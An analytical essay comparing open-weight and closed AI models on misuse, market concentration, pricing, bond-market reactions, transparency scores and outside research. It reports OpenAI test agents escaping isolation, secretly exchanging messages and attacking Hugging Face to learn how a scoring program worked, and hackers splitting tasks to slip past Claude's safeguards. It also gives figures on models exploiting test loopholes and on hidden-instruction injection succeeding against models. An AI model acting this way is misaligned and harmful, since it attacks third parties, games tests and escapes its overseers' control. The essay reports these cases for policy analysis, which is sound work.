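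Some developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. When the protein study began, nobody had tested how easily an attacker could undo this filtering.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Closed weights are supposed to keep a dangerous model under its developer's control, but OpenAI lost control of two of its models in July 2026. According to ORF Middle East, a research organisation, the models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was more capable.

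METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and published its findings that August. OpenAI had been running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to reveal how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

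The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before anyone knew who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realized only on July 20 that its own agents were the likely cause. OpenAI controlled the weights and the computers, so it could have stopped the agents at any moment, but it didn't know during the attack that it needed to.

The incident shows that closed weights are not enough to prevent harm, but it doesn't show that open weights would have been safer. Nobody had stolen or downloaded the models, and publishing them wouldn't have made OpenAI's test more secure. It would have let other people run the same agents where OpenAI couldn't shut them down. Better isolation and monitoring would have helped whether the weights were open or closed.

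Openness did matter to the defence, because Hugging Face contained the attack with an open model, GLM-5.2, after a closed model's safeguards got in the way. ORF Middle East argues that labs limit their best hacking models to a few hundred approved organisations and can't predict who will be attacked next, which fits what happened to Hugging Face. It also says restrictions have moved the frontier to Chinese open-weight labs without reducing attacks. Testing that claim would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without the restrictions, which nobody knows.

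Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believes that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who could put GLM-5.2 to work immediately, so its success is weak evidence about organisations without such engineers.

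### Documented misuse

Some of the best-documented cases of serious misuse involve closed models. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which hackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of their work, as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises. The hackers divided the attack into smaller tasks, and Anthropic's safeguards didn't stop them at first. But because they were using Anthropic's servers, the company could see what they were doing and close their accounts.

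Criminals and spies use open-weight models too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug, which used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder model to generate commands for searching infected computers. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The malware accessed Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so in this case a host could still have cut off access.

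Image models provide clearer evidence of harm that a developer couldn't stop. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were downloading open image generators and using them offline to make sexual images of children. They could produce as many images as they liked without any company seeing their requests. These weren't frontier language models, though, and the crime takes little technical skill.

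Counting such cases won't reveal which kind of model causes more harm. Companies that run closed models monitor their users and publish reports about those they catch. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has a record to publish, and investigators may never learn which model a criminal used. Closed models also have far more users than most open ones, so they would produce more cases even if users of both kinds were equally likely to do harm.

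## Whether open weights spread power and allow scrutiny

Nobody records what people do with models on their own computers, so the ordinary uses of open-weight models are as hard to count as the criminal ones. Researchers testing the claimed benefits of openness have to rely on partial evidence, such as download counts, traffic through one marketplace and what companies choose to disclose.

### Downloads

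Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Total downloads grew sixfold in a year, and Chinese developers gained the most:

| Where the developers are based | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

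Alibaba's Qwen models alone reached 942 million, nearly twice the total for Meta's Llama.

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated software tests add downloads even when nobody uses the model. The count can also understate use, because a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds only one download. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the figures are a poor measure of demand for open models near the frontier.

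Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, removed some of this noise by counting one download per user per day. To calculate market shares, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Their data covers 851,000 models of all kinds, including image generators, from June 2020 to August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads. By 2025 more than half went to developers outside the top 20, up from about 20%. The researchers credited downloads of modified models to the original developer, so repackaged versions of Llama can't explain the change.

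That is good evidence that influence over open models spread out, but it is less clear whether it stayed that way. In February 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, people downloaded Qwen models more than twice as often as those of the next eight large developers combined, and 69% of new fine-tuned or adapted models started from Qwen. A market that three American companies once led may be coming to depend on one Chinese company.

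### Traffic and prices

Traffic figures come closer to measuring use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers built seven of the eight. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but these numbers come from OpenRouter's public rankings.

Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because they found its range of models and customers limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people can't get through an API elsewhere. Someone who wants GPT-6, for example, can buy it directly from OpenAI without appearing in OpenRouter's data.

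Token share also overstates open models' share of revenue when they cost less per token. If open models handled 60% of a marketplace's tokens and cost 30% as much per token as closed ones, they would bring in only about 31% of the revenue, which pays for training the next model.

A developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, which doesn't rely on one marketplace, found that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. These shares imply that every developer counted used at least one kind, so the survey can't show how common AI use is. Open models reached production, meaning real use by customers or staff, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The cost of computing was an obstacle for 27% of developers, and security, privacy or compliance for 26%. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla blames poor tools for the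 gap in production use. But some of the burden comes with openness itself, since a company that runs its own model has to do work that OpenAI would otherwise do for it.

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones, though the size of the discount depends on the comparison. According to Mozilla, on September 1, 2026, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. Two studies from 2025 estimated savings of 70% to 90% for models of equal ability. All these comparisons use prices per token, so the saving is smaller if the open model needs more tokens to finish a job.

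It is much harder to show that open models made closed ones cheaper. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, but better chips, better training methods and competition among closed labs also reduce prices. One of the 2025 studies offers more direct evidence. On the marketplace it examined, the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities, as they would if customers treated the two as substitutes.

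Developers of open models can raise prices too. On August 16, 2026, DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output tokens. Its customers could move to another host, but anyone who needed the best model still had to pay a closed lab. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

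### How bond markets reacted

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied the yields on American government bonds, which are the interest rates investors earn on them. The aim was to look for signs that investors expect open models to change the economy differently from closed ones.

In theory, long-term interest rates rise if people expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. In either case they have less reason to save for the future, so borrowers must offer higher rates. An earlier study found that yields instead fell around the release of new AI models, but nearly all of those models were closed.

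Björkegren added open-weight models, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. He examined the period from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, in case news had leaked early. These periods often overlapped, so he estimated the effects of both kinds of release together:

*daily change in yield = effect of nearby open releases + effect of nearby closed releases + average trend + unexplained change*

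He then added up the daily effects over the whole period around each release. The yield on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around a closed release and rose by 11 to 15 around an open one. When he combined all the releases, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The gap between open and closed releases held up in most of his checks, including comparisons with thousands of random sets of dates. The rise around open releases was less certain, and in some tests he couldn't separate it from the general trend. The models' test scores, their distance from the frontier and their country of origin didn't explain the gap.

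Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that investors think openness is good. Yields could rise because investors expect faster growth, because they see a greater risk of catastrophe, or because open models lead more companies to borrow for their own hardware. Supporters and critics of open weights could both cite the result. The sample is also small, and the 47 periods overlap, since they add up to roughly twice as many trading days as there were in those years. Other economic news may also have happened to fall near one kind of release.

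Share prices would be a more direct test of competition, because a strong free model should hurt companies that sell closed ones. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and other large technology companies did worse around open releases than around closed ones. But Björkegren found these results too noisy to rely on, and the difference reversed for Google and Amazon when he included 2025.

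### Who controls an open model

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that releasing a model leaves most of the power over AI where it was. Smith and colleagues, whose co-authors include Widder, set out the main parts of the argument:

- Training and running large models takes enormous computing power, so the owners of chips and data centres influence who can take part.
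- The developer chooses the training data and decides what to release, when and on what terms.
- Large companies also run the platforms and tools that others build with. Meta created PyTorch, a free toolkit for making AI models, and whoever guides such a tool can influence how everyone else works.
- Outsiders improve an open model for free, and its developer can use their improvements to strengthen its own position.

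IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B, a small open model, cost $10 million to build, with only $2 million of that spent on the final main training run. A university that downloads Granite avoids that cost, but it still depends on IBM or another company to pay for a successor. Companies that distribute models can also be sold without users having a say. For example, Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026.

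Defenders of open weights reply that a supplier has less power over customers who can leave and take the model with them. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) accepts much of the criticism of large AI companies, but argues that even partly open resources let other firms cut costs, build skills and perhaps catch up.

Meta's experience shows how quickly users can leave, even when a company owns data centres and PyTorch. In January 2025 its models handled 37.4% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand recorded on OpenRouter. A year later none of them was among the ten busiest open models, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi had taken over most of the traffic.

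Customers can switch between closed models too, but open weights also let them keep a model after its developer withdraws it. That limits what a developer can do to people who already use its model. It gives them no say in what the developer builds next, and it doesn't help them escape the companies that sell chips and rent out servers. Being able to leave a developer hardly affects those kinds of power, and Widder and his colleagues are mostly right about them.

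Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers to study who makes the decisions inside 14 open model projects, including company teams, research institutes and volunteer groups on four continents. A fairly small group, working with partners it had selected, usually did the early work of settling a project's goals, data and design. Participation widened after release, when outsiders could fine-tune the model, test it and report problems. By then the core team had made the most expensive decisions.

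Some projects involve more people from the start. BLOOM did, but Hugging Face coordinated the contributors and the French government subsidised the supercomputer. Marin, a newer project, publishes its research as it goes and lets outsiders review the code. Outsiders may not stay involved even where they can contribute. Earlier research found that users of open models tend to rush to each new release and then move on, whereas open source software often keeps a stable community for years.

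The interviews show how such projects work but not how common each arrangement is, because the researchers chose the 14 projects for variety. The developers were also describing their own work.

### Whether open developers disclose more

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, with a point for each adequate disclosure. The questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power (34 questions), the model and its release (30), and how people use it and how the company deals with problems (36).

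Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six, including xAI. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Each company could then respond before the scores became final.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. OpenAI fell 14 points from the year before and Meta fell 29, leaving both in the 30s. Among the six companies included in every edition, these two went from the top two places in the first edition, in 2023, to the bottom two in 2025.

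The average fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but 55 of the questions were new and some of the old ones had become stricter, so the fall reflects both real secrecy and a harder test. The 2025 scores are also out of date for current products. The researchers assessed OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 3, but not gpt-oss or Meta's Muse models.

The percentages below show how many of the available points each company earned:

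| Topic | OpenAI (closed) | xAI (closed) | Meta (open weights) | IBM (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data | 8% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| What the data contains | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Computing power | 0% | 11% | 22% | 100% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Risks | 60% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

People who downloaded Llama 4 could study the model directly, and Meta disclosed more than OpenAI about how it made its model. But Meta disclosed much less about risks and safeguards, including the dangers it had looked for.

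In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers of open-weight models did better as a group than the eight closed developers in all three parts of the index, with overall averages of about 50 and 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, account for the lead. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30, and they make some of the most widely used open models. The index also gives developers a point just for publishing weights.

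Only IBM released code that would let others train its model as well as run it. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues.

### What outsiders have learned

Outsiders can test how a model behaves without having its weights. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests of closed and open models that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. In one test, OpenAI's closed GPT-6.2 Astra cheated by exploiting a loophole to get a good score 0.8% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.7 did so 50.9% of the time. In another, attackers hid instructions in material the models had to read. They succeeded against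 Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and open models generally did worse than closed ones, so being open to inspection had not made them safer.

Other findings depended on having the weights, such as the discovery that a model's refusals rely largely on a single internal pattern. Weights also keep old versions available for comparison. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) used politically sensitive pictures to test downloadable models that interpret images. Two older Chinese models refused 9% and 11.1% of requests, but the newest one, GLM-4.6V-Flash, refused only 0.1%, less than any of the non-Chinese models. A low refusal rate was weak evidence of good answers or less censorship, because all the models, Chinese or not, failed to convey the expected facts in 77% to 92% of cases. Researchers could have put the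 same questions to a model through an API, but only while its developer still offered that version.

Finding out what a model learned from requires access to its training data. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) measured the languages in the open datasets on Hugging Face. English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the total by size, although English speakers are 18.5% of the world's population. Spanish-only datasets made up 0.2%, compared with 6.8% of people. Some of the remaining data mixes several languages, so Spanish is less scarce than this suggests. Nobody outside OpenAI or Meta can do the same count for the data used to train GPT-6 or Llama.

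To find out whether particular training data causes a behaviour, researchers also have to repeat the training without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with documents about dangerous biology.

### Which founding aims each kind of release serves

OpenAI's founders wanted to publish research, let everyone use the technology and spread its benefits, and each aim calls for a different kind of release:

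| What an outsider wants to do | What it takes | OpenAI's founding aim |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model or test its behaviour | API access | Widely shared benefits |
| Adapt a model privately, or keep it after the developer withdraws it | Weights and hardware | Technology that everyone can use; no control by a single company |
| Study how a model works inside | Weights | Open research, in part |
| Check what a model learned from | Training data | Open research |
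| Repeat the training, or change one step of it | Training data, training code and a lot of computing power | Open research; more groups able to build AI |

OpenAI could serve the research aim without releasing its weights. If it published the training code and the data it may lawfully share, outsiders could check much of its work, though competitors would learn from it too. With gpt-oss, it instead released the weights and withheld most of what outsiders would need to find out why the model behaves as it does.

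The founders also wanted AI to be evenly distributed, but what people can do with published weights depends on their hardware. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.
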